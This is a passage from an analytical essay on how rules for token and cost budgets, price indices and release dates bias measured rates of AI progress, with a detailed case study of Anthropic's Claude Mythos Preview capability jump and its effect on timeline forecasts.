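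A small fixed budget can instead overstate progress. Suppose an older model needs 3 million tokens to solve a problem and its successor needs 2 million. With a cap of 2.5 million, the score on that problem rises from zero to one. Someone who faces that cap does benefit, but the older model could also have solved the problem with more tokens. The same number of tokens can also cost different amounts, since prices per token differ between models.

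The best-setting rule correctly measures what the best available systems can do for someone willing to pay for them, and growth in budgets is part of that progress. The rate is too high when the analyst reads it as the improvement in the models themselves. In the formula, the excess is what the older model would also have gained from the new budget. The rule can also give too low a rate if an evaluator assumes that the highest effort is the best when a lower one scores higher, or stops at a budget where the newest model is still improving.

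To separate these effects for any two models, an evaluator needs only each model's score at the old budget and at the new one, which are the four cells of the invented table. The evaluator usually already has the older model's score at the old budget, and can read the newer model's score at that budget from the early part of its long runs, subject to the reservation about planning. The only extra expense is rerunning the older model with the larger budget while its developer still offers it.

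## Progress measured at a fixed cost

A fall in the number of tokens a task needs can overstate the fall in its cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost roughly three times as much.

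The *fixed-cost rule* gives every model the same amount of money to spend. The fixed-budget rule gives them the same number of tokens, and the best-setting rule does not take spending into account. Under the fixed-cost rule, the amount can be a set sum per task or a share of what a person would charge to do the task. At $5 per task, a one-hour task and a ten-hour task get the same budget. At a tenth of the wage of an engineer who earns $120 an hour, the one-hour task gets $12 and the ten-hour task gets $120.

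### What a price brings in

A customer's bill for one task is roughly

cost = tokens × computation per token × cost of computation × markup

A better model can reduce the first two terms. The third depends on chips, and the fourth on how much profit the seller takes. Holding the bill constant prevents a new model from scoring higher just by using more compute, but cheaper chips and thinner margins can still be mistaken for improvements in the model. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year.

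The earlier formula for a trend with a budget shows the size of the effect. Set d to zero, and suppose that the price of a token falls by a factor of 10^f each year. A budget of D then buys 10^f times as many tokens each year, and

S = a + (b + c·f)·t + c·log D

The fixed-cost rate is b + c·f, compared with a fixed-budget rate of b. With the invented values b = 8 and c = 3, chips that improve by 49% a year add about half a point to the yearly rate, and a tenfold price cut each year would add three points.

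The choice of rule can matter much more when two models use a large budget differently. The scores in this table are also invented.

| | $2 per task | $20 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 62 |
| New model | 66 | 75 |

Suppose maximum effort costs $2 per task on the old model and $20 on the new one, and the new model's announcement reports a 15-point gain with both at maximum effort. If both models spend $2 per task, the gain is only 6 points. If both spend $20, enough for ten attempts by the old model, the gain is 13 points. The larger budget therefore adds 9 points to the new model's score but only 2 to the old model's.

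Suppose the developer halves the new model's price to win customers, without changing the model itself. The $2 budget then buys twice as many tokens. If the model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of tokens used, the gain at $2 grows from 6 points to nearly 9.

### Ord's argument that the gains were bought

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the gains in reasoning models come from using more compute on each answer. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had trained it from. He plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens it produced and used a trend line to estimate its score with as few tokens as the older model used. He attributed the difference between that estimate and the older model's score to reinforcement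 learning, and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These results come from one pair of models from one developer. A straight trend line also exaggerates the split on the AIME problems, where the older model scored close to zero, though Ord finds that longer answers still account for the larger share with a curved line. A bigger problem is that reinforcement learning deserves some credit for the gains in the second column too, since Ord accepts that it taught the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. His point is that a developer pays for training once, while longer reasoning costs money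 every time the model answers.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that further reinforcement learning will also help mainly by making longer reasoning useful. He relies partly on OpenAI's charts for o1, in which a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much training. Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axis, the charts have few points, and another study found that a better training method more than doubled the slope.

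None of those benchmarks measures time horizons. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 included a chart that plots each model's time horizon against the money spent per task. In December 2025 Ord used this chart to calculate an hourly cost, dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it, so that he could compare it with an engineer's $120 an hour.

Every model became expensive near the limit of its ability. xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At those rates, a two-hour task cost roughly $240, about 24 times as much as a 45-minute task, though it was less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could do, almost three times the human rate, and it failed half of them.

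Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. If that continues, models will be too expensive to use on long tasks when they first become able to do them, and a forecast based on METR's trend will be too early for anyone on a budget.

The correlation is weak, however, and it holds across models rather than over time. GPT-5 came out four months after o3, had a longer horizon, and cost about a third as much per hour near its limit. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the chart used estimated prices for OpenAI's reasoning models. Ord suspects those models were several times cheaper than estimated.

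### Cost compared with what?

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) replied that a larger bill doesn't by itself mean a model is less affordable, because a person also needs twice the time and twice the pay for a task twice as long. Greenblatt therefore proposes measuring spending as a share of the human cost of the same task.

If a new model can do longer tasks at the same share of what a person would cost, Greenblatt counts this as an improvement in the model. He reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that require a larger share. Those gains can't continue indefinitely, because at some point hiring a person is cheaper. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from better models, with some exceptions, such as the advances behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His curves use made-up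 data to illustrate the distinction, so they are not evidence that he is right.

In Greenblatt's drawing, the newer model is better throughout. Ord replied that METR's curves for OpenAI's later reasoning models cross, so a newer model is cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. Greenblatt objected that METR had produced the low-budget part of each curve by cutting long runs short. He said this was especially unfair to GPT-5, which tended to finish part of the work when its budget was nearly gone. Ord agreed that the curves do not show the best performance available at each cost.

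The two measures are closer than the exchange suggests. Ord's hourly cost already takes account of the length of the task. Dividing it by the human wage w gives Greenblatt's share:

share of human cost = K / (w × H)

where K is the cost of the task and H the time a person would need. If H and K both grow eightfold in a year, the absolute cost is eight times higher but the share is unchanged. If K grows sixteenfold, the share doubles.

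Ord and Greenblatt mainly differ over which point on the curve to use. Ord looks at the longest tasks a model can do, where GPT-5 costs as much as a person. Greenblatt looks at how long a task a model can do for a small fraction of what a person costs, and on 45-minute tasks GPT-5 costs about 11% as much as a person. METR's published horizons come from the plateau, the part of the curve Ord uses, so they can include gains that require spending a larger fraction of the human cost. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord says he wouldn't be surprised if METR's horizons kept rising partly through higher spending, because his concern is cost and METR's benchmark largely ignores it.

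A comment under Redwood Research's copy of the post suggests checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. METR's total spending isn't enough to determine this, because METR sometimes keeps paying for tokens long after a model has reached its plateau.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for comparing agents and people on the same budget. An agent's *expenditure horizon* on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a human would make equal progress. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and the human for larger ones. This assumes that an agent runs out of useful ideas sooner than a person does. An agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no expenditure horizon.

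METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two of the leading contestants about six of their improvements and had an AI model estimate the hours of work behind every record. After METR scaled up these estimates to match the interviews, a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

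METR then let six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record training time of about 86 seconds. Each model had up to five days and $10,000 to spend on tokens and experiments, and experiments took 70 to 90% of the money in most runs. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran the claimed improvements many times. The reruns showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

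These horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest price, the ranking of the two models reverses. Some gains were also less useful than they looked. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected others as too closely fitted to the contest's finishing line. On the other hand, the starting record already included improvements found by AI, which left less for the agents to discover. METR also considers its setup wasteful, since the agents had constant access to 32 chips and ran many unnecessary experiments.

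The expenditure horizon compares AI and human work at equal cost, as Greenblatt's argument requires. It can't yet give a rate of progress, because the horizon for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to $2,300 with GPT-5.5, and a doubling time can't be calculated from a starting value of zero. Estimating a trend would require results from several more generations of models and on more than one problem.

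### Cheaper at a fixed score, dearer at the frontier

Ordinary benchmarks provide longer series. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on three benchmarks by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date

where logit(score) is log(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in the cost of reaching a given score. For the main results they used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. They also turned the calculation round and measured how fast the logit score rose, with and without an adjustment for cost.

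| Benchmark | Cost of a given score falls each year by a factor of | 90% interval | Yearly rise in logit score | Yearly rise at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall as a factor of five to ten per year. Their result for SWE-bench Verified comes from 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

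On GPQA Diamond, a model that starts at 50% would reach about 79% a year later on the unadjusted trend, but only 66% at fixed cost. Adjusting for cost therefore removes about half of the progress, or about a third when measured against the record-setting models, whose logit score rose by 1.00 a year. On the other two benchmarks, the records rose only 12 to 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. Higher spending thus accounts for a substantial part of the progress on GPQA Diamond and a small part on the other two, much less than Ord's shares suggest. But Ord used a different method, holding tokens constant and looking at the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model.

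While a given score became cheaper to reach, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold each year. The questions in these benchmarks stay the same, so the cost of having humans answer them also stays the same. The increase therefore counts as inference scaling even under Greenblatt's stricter definition, although running the model may still cost only a small fraction of what humans would.

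Only part of the fall in cost reflects better models. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of the computing. For these models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the AIME problems. Dividing by the improvement in chips leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, including training data. On the AIME problems, the yearly factor for all models was 2.5 times the factor for open-weight models alone, and they attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins. The intervals for open and closed models overlap widely, so the figure of 2.5 is uncertain.

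In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that high prices are temporary because the cost of doing the same work falls over time. Ord's horizon data include only models that were among the best at release, so they can't show how cheaply later models do the same work. Developers cut costs by training small models to imitate large ones, shortening the reasoning and serving tokens more efficiently. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it and the price falls tenfold each year, it will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch warns that the small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, and it agrees with Ord that a new ability is expensive for users at first. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that prices fall 13-fold a year.

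Both trends affect progress at a fixed cost. Suppose that the cost of the best performance rises by a factor r each year, while the cost of any given performance falls by a factor g. Each year's best result then takes longer to come within a fixed budget than the previous year's did, and the wait grows by log r / log g years for every year of frontier progress. This works like a lengthening release lag:

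fixed-cost rate = frontier rate / (1 + log r / log g)

With r = 3 and g = 10, progress at a fixed cost is 68% as fast as at the frontier. With r = 18 and g = 5, it is 36% as fast. The regressions gave higher figures, 68% on GPQA Diamond and almost 90% on the other two benchmarks, possibly because record-setting models cost more to run than their scores required, which would make r too high. In either case, users on a limited budget still see progress, but it is slower than the frontier chart shows.

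### Why price indices disagree

Prices fell much less by a broader measure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate the price per token of a model with a given capability in each month. From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), whereas a fivefold to tenfold fall would be 80% to 90%.

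The difference arises partly because Zhu tracks the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues mostly track the cheapest way to reach a given score. But even the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 fell by only 37% per year. The period also matters, because half of the index's total fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

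Any measured rate of progress at a fixed cost also depends on how far apart the capability scale places models, not just on how it ranks them. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that newer models may have seen during training, the ranking hardly changed, but under one standard correction for measurement error, the estimated yearly price decline shrank from 53% to 30%.

Prices per token also don't reflect changes in how many tokens a task takes. Zhu estimates the price of a completed task with three series that begin in different months and use different estimation windows. The series starting in April 2025 rises by 36% a year, the one starting in September 2025 more than doubles each year, and the one starting in March 2026 falls by 38% a year. The intervals for all three rates include zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result of an earlier version. The token counts come from a single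 measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate of a thirteenfold fall, so they can't be used to test that estimate. Zhu recommends measuring token use every month, which would show whether completed tasks are getting cheaper.

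## The Claude Mythos Preview jump as a test case

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the trend of the company's earlier models, and some readers wondered whether AI progress had become several times faster. The model is a good case for testing that idea because it came only 61 days after the previous record holder, Claude Opus 4.6, so an error of a few weeks in either date changes the measured rate a lot. Results from later models also show how much of the speed-up lasted.

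### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. The Mythos Preview system card introduced a test to watch for this, which compares the recent pace of improvement with the earlier pace.

The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and evaluations connect the two datasets, so AECI scores can't be compared with public ones.

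Anthropic follows the best-setting rule, entering each effort setting as if it were a separate model and keeping the highest-scoring one, and uses only frontier records. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one line before it and another after it, and calculates

slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint / points per year before it

Anthropic tried placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio of growth after the break to growth before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

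Anthropic checked whether the ratio stayed stable when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at release.

### Why one jump gives several ratios

The slope ratio rises if progress becomes faster, but a one-off jump raises it too. Suppose the old trend rises by b points a year and the newest model is J points above it, T years after the breakpoint. A line from the old trend at the breakpoint to the new model has a slope of b + J/T, so

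slope ratio = 1 + J / (b × T)

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives values for b and J. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year (b), and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it (J). The ratio is 2.2 when measured from Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before Mythos Preview, and 3.6 when measured from Opus 4.6, which came out 61 days before. The second ratio is higher because the same jump is measured over a shorter window. Anthropic's fits gave 1.86 and 4.3 because they use more of the data and an earlier version of the index, but the ratio is again higher for Opus 4.6.

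If all later models returned to a slope of 13.6 while keeping the 5.8-point lead, the ratio measured from Opus 4.6 would fall to 1.4 after one year and 1.2 after two. A high ratio straight after a jump is therefore weak evidence of the future pace. Anthropic warned that it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

The steepest of Anthropic's slopes needs particular caution. At 67.4 points a year, the fitted line rises 11.3 points in 61 days, but the two models are only seven or eight points apart on Anthropic's charts, so the line can't pass through both scores.

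### Moving the dates

Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old line on 7 April. The line had risen 2.3 points in the 61 days since Opus 4.6 came out, so Mythos Preview was 8.1 points above where the line had been then. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, the slope between the two models by release date is 48 points a year.

The two-model formula gives the time between the two development dates as 61 days plus Opus 4.6's lag minus Mythos Preview's lag. A longer lag for Opus 4.6 therefore makes the slope flatter, and a longer lag for Mythos Preview makes it steeper. Anthropic has reported that it first used Mythos Preview internally 42 days before announcing it, but has not published the equivalent date for Opus 4.6. Outside testers had a version of Opus 4.6 12 days before its release, so its lag was probably at least that long. The table shows the result for several possible lags.

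| Lag of Opus 4.6 (days) | Time between development dates (days) | Slope (points a year) | Ratio to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 31 | 95 | 7.0 |
| 42 | 61 | 48 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 79 | 37 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 109 | 27 | 2.0 |
| 198 | 217 | 13.6 | 1.0 |

In the last row, release lags explain the whole jump. For that to be true, Anthropic would have to have had a model as good as Opus 4.6 in late July 2025, four months before it released the weaker Opus 4.5. That is very hard to believe, because Anthropic was competing for customers with each release.

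The table uses a lag of 42 days for Mythos Preview, but the true lag was shorter, possibly zero, if staff first received a weaker version. If it was zero and Opus 4.6 had a lag of 60 days, the development dates are 121 days apart and the slope is 24 points a year, still 1.8 times the old trend.

If the lag was 12 to 60 days for Opus 4.6 and 0 to 42 days for Mythos Preview, the ratio is between 1.8 and 7.0. The 60-day upper limit is a guess. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, suspects that Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models. If the model had already reached its final ability before that delay, the ratio is in the upper part of the range. Anthropic may instead have announced the model unusually early in its development, since it did not have to prepare it for the public, which would make the lower part more likely. Either way, Mythos Preview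 was a real advance on the old trend, but the dates are too uncertain to show how fast progress was over those two months.

### AI Futures' later date for Mythos Preview

AI Futures, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, also changed Mythos Preview's date, but moved it later. The group bases its forecasts of when AI will automate coding partly on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes, in its simplest model, that this quantity grows exponentially.

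According to AI Futures, surveys of Anthropic's staff put coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, a doubling time of about two months.

AI Futures thinks this is too fast to extrapolate because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend. It therefore uses the date on which the old trend would have reached the model's score. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that rises 13.6 points a year, so the trend would have reached that score about five months (0.43 years) later, around 10 September 2026. The same 3.6 doublings then take about 12 months, which gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, close to AI Futures' own figure of about 3.5.

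Using this adjustment to test whether progress sped up would be circular. If an analyst moves every model that beats the trend to the date when the trend would have reached the same performance, no acceleration can appear.

AI Futures instead uses the new date to work out how uplift depends on capability, which requires only the models' scores. If the best model at the time of the first survey was on the old line, Anthropic gained about 7.9 points from seven months of ordinary progress and another 5.8 from the jump. Spread over 3.6 doublings of (uplift − 1), those 13.7 points come to 3.8 points per doubling.

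AI Futures uses the old trend to convert points back into months. At 13.6 points a year, gaining 3.8 points takes 3.4 months. At 28.8 points a year, Anthropic's late slope with the break at Opus 4.5, it takes 1.6 months, which is less than the two months AI Futures started with. The correction is therefore right if the jump was a one-off, but not if a faster trend had begun. Telling which is true requires scores from models released after April 2026.

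The survey answers are probably a weaker point than the date. The figure of 4 comes from an informal Slack poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic cautions that quick answers to such a question are unlikely to be reliable. If staff had overstated uplift minus 1 by the same factor in both surveys, the error would cancel, as a constant release lag does, but not if they overstated it only in the second. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures puts current uplift at about 2. Going from 1.25 to 2 takes two doublings of uplift minus 1 instead of 3.6, which gives a doubling time of about six months with the later date for Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think uplift is growing more slowly than the surveys suggest.

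### Size, effort and the choice of benchmarks

The simplest explanation for a one-off jump would be a larger model. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. thezvi thinks the extra size put it above the trend, because Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on the old line a few days later. If that is right, the jump appears where Anthropic's chart moves from the smaller tier to the larger one. A larger model normally needs more computation per token, so part of the jump would disappear under the fixed-cost rule.

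The best-setting rule could also have enlarged the 8.1-point jump, if Mythos Preview gained more from its highest-scoring setting than Opus 4.6 did. No published AECI scores compare the two models at equal effort, so the size of this effect is unknown. On Epoch's public index, OpenAI's Pro versions score between 0.3 and 3 points more than the standard versions, though the two scales differ, so this is only a rough guide. If effort contributed three points to the jump, the remaining 5.1 points in 61 days would still be a rate of about 30 points a year.

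Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Few benchmarks in the index are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's capabilities precisely. Anthropic accepts that another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

When Anthropic recalculated the index in June, Mythos Preview's best version scored 158.9 (95% interval 156.2 to 162.8). If the old line is exactly right, the model is roughly 3 to 10 points above it. Over 61 days, that implies a slope of 32 to 72 points a year, so uncertainty about the scores affects the rate almost as much as uncertainty about the dates.

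Even this interval is probably too narrow. Anthropic calculates it by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so any two selections share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread of the results is only half the standard error you would get by treating the benchmarks as a random sample of all possible ones. If the same is true of the AECI, the interval should be about twice as wide, and its lower end would almost touch the old trend. Resampling also can't reveal a bias shared by the whole collection, which could arise if, for instance, Anthropic tends to train its models for the kinds of task it tests internally.

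However, a much smaller set of tests gave a similar result. Anthropic used only 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8, and on these Mythos Preview was 4.2 points ahead of Opus 4.7, compared with about 4.5 in the Opus 4.7 system card. The gap between those two models, at least, doesn't depend on one particular mix of tests.

### Epoch's cybersecurity index

Outside researchers found a jump of similar size in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can develop an exploit, meaning a way to use a known software flaw to cause harm. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its 5.8-point lead on the AECI is equivalent to about five months of progress at 13.6 points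 a year.

The two results aren't fully independent, because some of Epoch's data come from the developers, including Anthropic's own test of attacks on digital contracts. But much of the gain also came from AISI's simulated networks and two newer exploit benchmarks. The newer benchmarks matter because several of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which made the two models look equal.

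Some testers had used the early checkpoint, which added to the confusion. That checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, but the version that partners received on 7 April was much stronger. People who saw no large lead over GPT-5.5 were often right about the version they were discussing.

The two versions also show why a score and a date must come from the same checkpoint. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April and was about three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, at a level the trend would reach in late July. Suppose the early checkpoint was the version Anthropic's staff first used on 24 February and was exactly as good as GPT-5.5. It would then have been about five months ahead of the trend on that day. The April version was seven months ahead on 7 April. Pairing the April version's score with the February date would give a lead of more than eight months, which neither version had.

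Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws than in exploiting them. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the model's release, but also with a surge in spending, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. The number of flaws found, like a benchmark score, rises with spending as well as ability, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program that maintainers had reportedly already examined with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

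### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. One was that the people behind the main advances told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them little significant help. This is Anthropic's most direct evidence, but also the hardest to check, because the company has shared the details only with selected reviewers.

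It also points out that the test is backward-looking. Earlier models helped build Mythos Preview, so its score reflects their contribution to research. Any contribution by Mythos Preview itself would show up in the scores of later models.

The third reason is that the fourfold productivity gain in the staff survey speeds up overall progress by less than fourfold, because researchers who work faster still have to wait for computing time to test their ideas. Anthropic estimates that productivity would have to rise about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it observed, to double the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt is much less sceptical, and estimates that a fourfold productivity gain already makes progress about 1.75 times as fast.

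If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate. By Greenblatt's, an uplift of 5.6 would double it. The disagreement matters much more for models built with the help of Mythos Preview than for Mythos Preview itself. At the earlier survey's uplift of 1.25, progress would have been 4% faster by Anthropic's estimate and 9% faster by Greenblatt's. At an uplift of 2, it would have been 14% or 32% faster. Under either estimate, uplift doesn't come close to explaining a doubled slope unless earlier models helped far more than staff reported.

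Finally, Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions of its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic only investigated positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed. The follow-ups also examined what the model did once it was built, which doesn't explain how it became so good.

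### What the later models showed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged Opus 4.7 was the weaker model. It was only about one point above the old AECI trend, within the error bars. This shows that the jump did not extend to all of Anthropic's models, but it is poor evidence on whether Mythos Preview sped up research. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably finished before they started.

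The table lists the AECI scores in the order Anthropic published them. The two Opus 4 models' scores come from the smaller set of 11 evaluations, so their exact distance from the others is less reliable.

| Model | AECI score | 95% interval | Compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | not given | on it |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | not given | on it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | above it |
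| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | above it |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | above it |

Claude Mythos 5 was the first test of whether the steeper slope would last. It came out 63 days after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher, a rate of 13.8 points a year, which is almost the same as the old rate of 13.6. Anthropic therefore reads the April jump as a one-time upward shift of the old trend. If each model had been speeding up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview, but it was about equally far above.

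METR's preliminary tests of Mythos 5 led to a similar conclusion. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 generally beat an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could do. METR called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. However, the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, and METR relied partly on information from Anthropic.

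Claude Opus 5 followed in July and scored 0.8 points higher than Mythos 5. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5, the AECI rose 3.2 points in 108 days, or 10.8 points a year. Anthropic found no further change in slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive. Its internal measures of how much AI speeds up research also showed no sudden change when Opus 5 arrived.

Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio because its score is statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. But it counted Mythos 5 as a record, even though that model's interval also overlaps heavily with Mythos Preview's. A strict frontier rule would include both models, and adding Opus 5 would lower the recent slope slightly.

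Opus 5 also makes the size explanation less convincing. It was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, by about as much as the larger Mythos models. If size alone had caused the jump, a model from the smaller tier shouldn't have matched them within four months. Perhaps the research advances that Anthropic credits for the jump took longer to reach the Opus models, or Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on output from a Mythos model. Anthropic may also have made Opus 5 larger than earlier Opus models. The published scores fit all these possibilities. Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, again scored on the shifted trend.

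A return to the old slope is the best reading of these results, but the scores are too imprecise to prove it. If the errors in the scores of Mythos Preview and Opus 5 are independent, the 95% range for the slope between them runs from below zero to about 30 points a year, so the pace could have doubled without showing clearly in the data. The true range is probably narrower, because the two models were scored on many of the same benchmarks and some of the errors probably cancel.

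The April jump could explain most of the speedup in METR's estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, without any lasting acceleration. In a least-squares fit over one year, a 5.8-point jump halfway through adds 8.7 points to the yearly slope. That would raise the ratio to 1.6 even if the old trend continued unchanged before and after the jump. The remaining difference could reflect a modest increase in pace, but it is also well within the uncertainty of the scores.

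## What the two biases do to forecasts

Many forecasts of AI milestones extend METR's time-horizon trend to the date when a model could do some very long task. If the best public model has a horizon of H, the target is H* and the doubling time is T months, the wait is

months to the target = T × log₂(H* / H) − lead

The lead is how many months developers' internal models are ahead of their public ones. A forecaster who only cares about public models sets the lead to zero.

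METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The table shows how long it would take to reach each target from there, assuming no lead. The 2,000-hour target, one working year, is only an illustration, because forecasters disagree about which horizon matters. The other two targets come from the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which applied them to 80% horizons.

| Target | Doublings needed | Wait if T is 3 months | Wait if T is 4 months | Wait if T is 7 months |
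|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | 4.4 | 13 months | 18 months | 31 months |
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | 22 months | 30 months | 52 months |
| 20,000 hours | 10.7 | 32 months | 43 months | 75 months |

A constant lead of four months brings every date in the table forward by four months. An error in the doubling time shifts later dates more, because it accumulates with each doubling. If METR's trend, like AISI's cyber trend, became 60% steeper with a larger token budget, its doubling time would fall from 4 months to 2.5. The 2,000-hour date would come 11 months earlier (18.5 months away instead of 29.5), and the 20,000-hour date would come 16 months earlier.

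An error in the score can also shift forecast dates, as a lead does. If a larger budget doubled today's horizon without changing the slope, each forecast threshold would be one doubling closer. With a doubling time of 4 months, every forecast date would be four months earlier.

### How AI 2027 corrected for unreleased models

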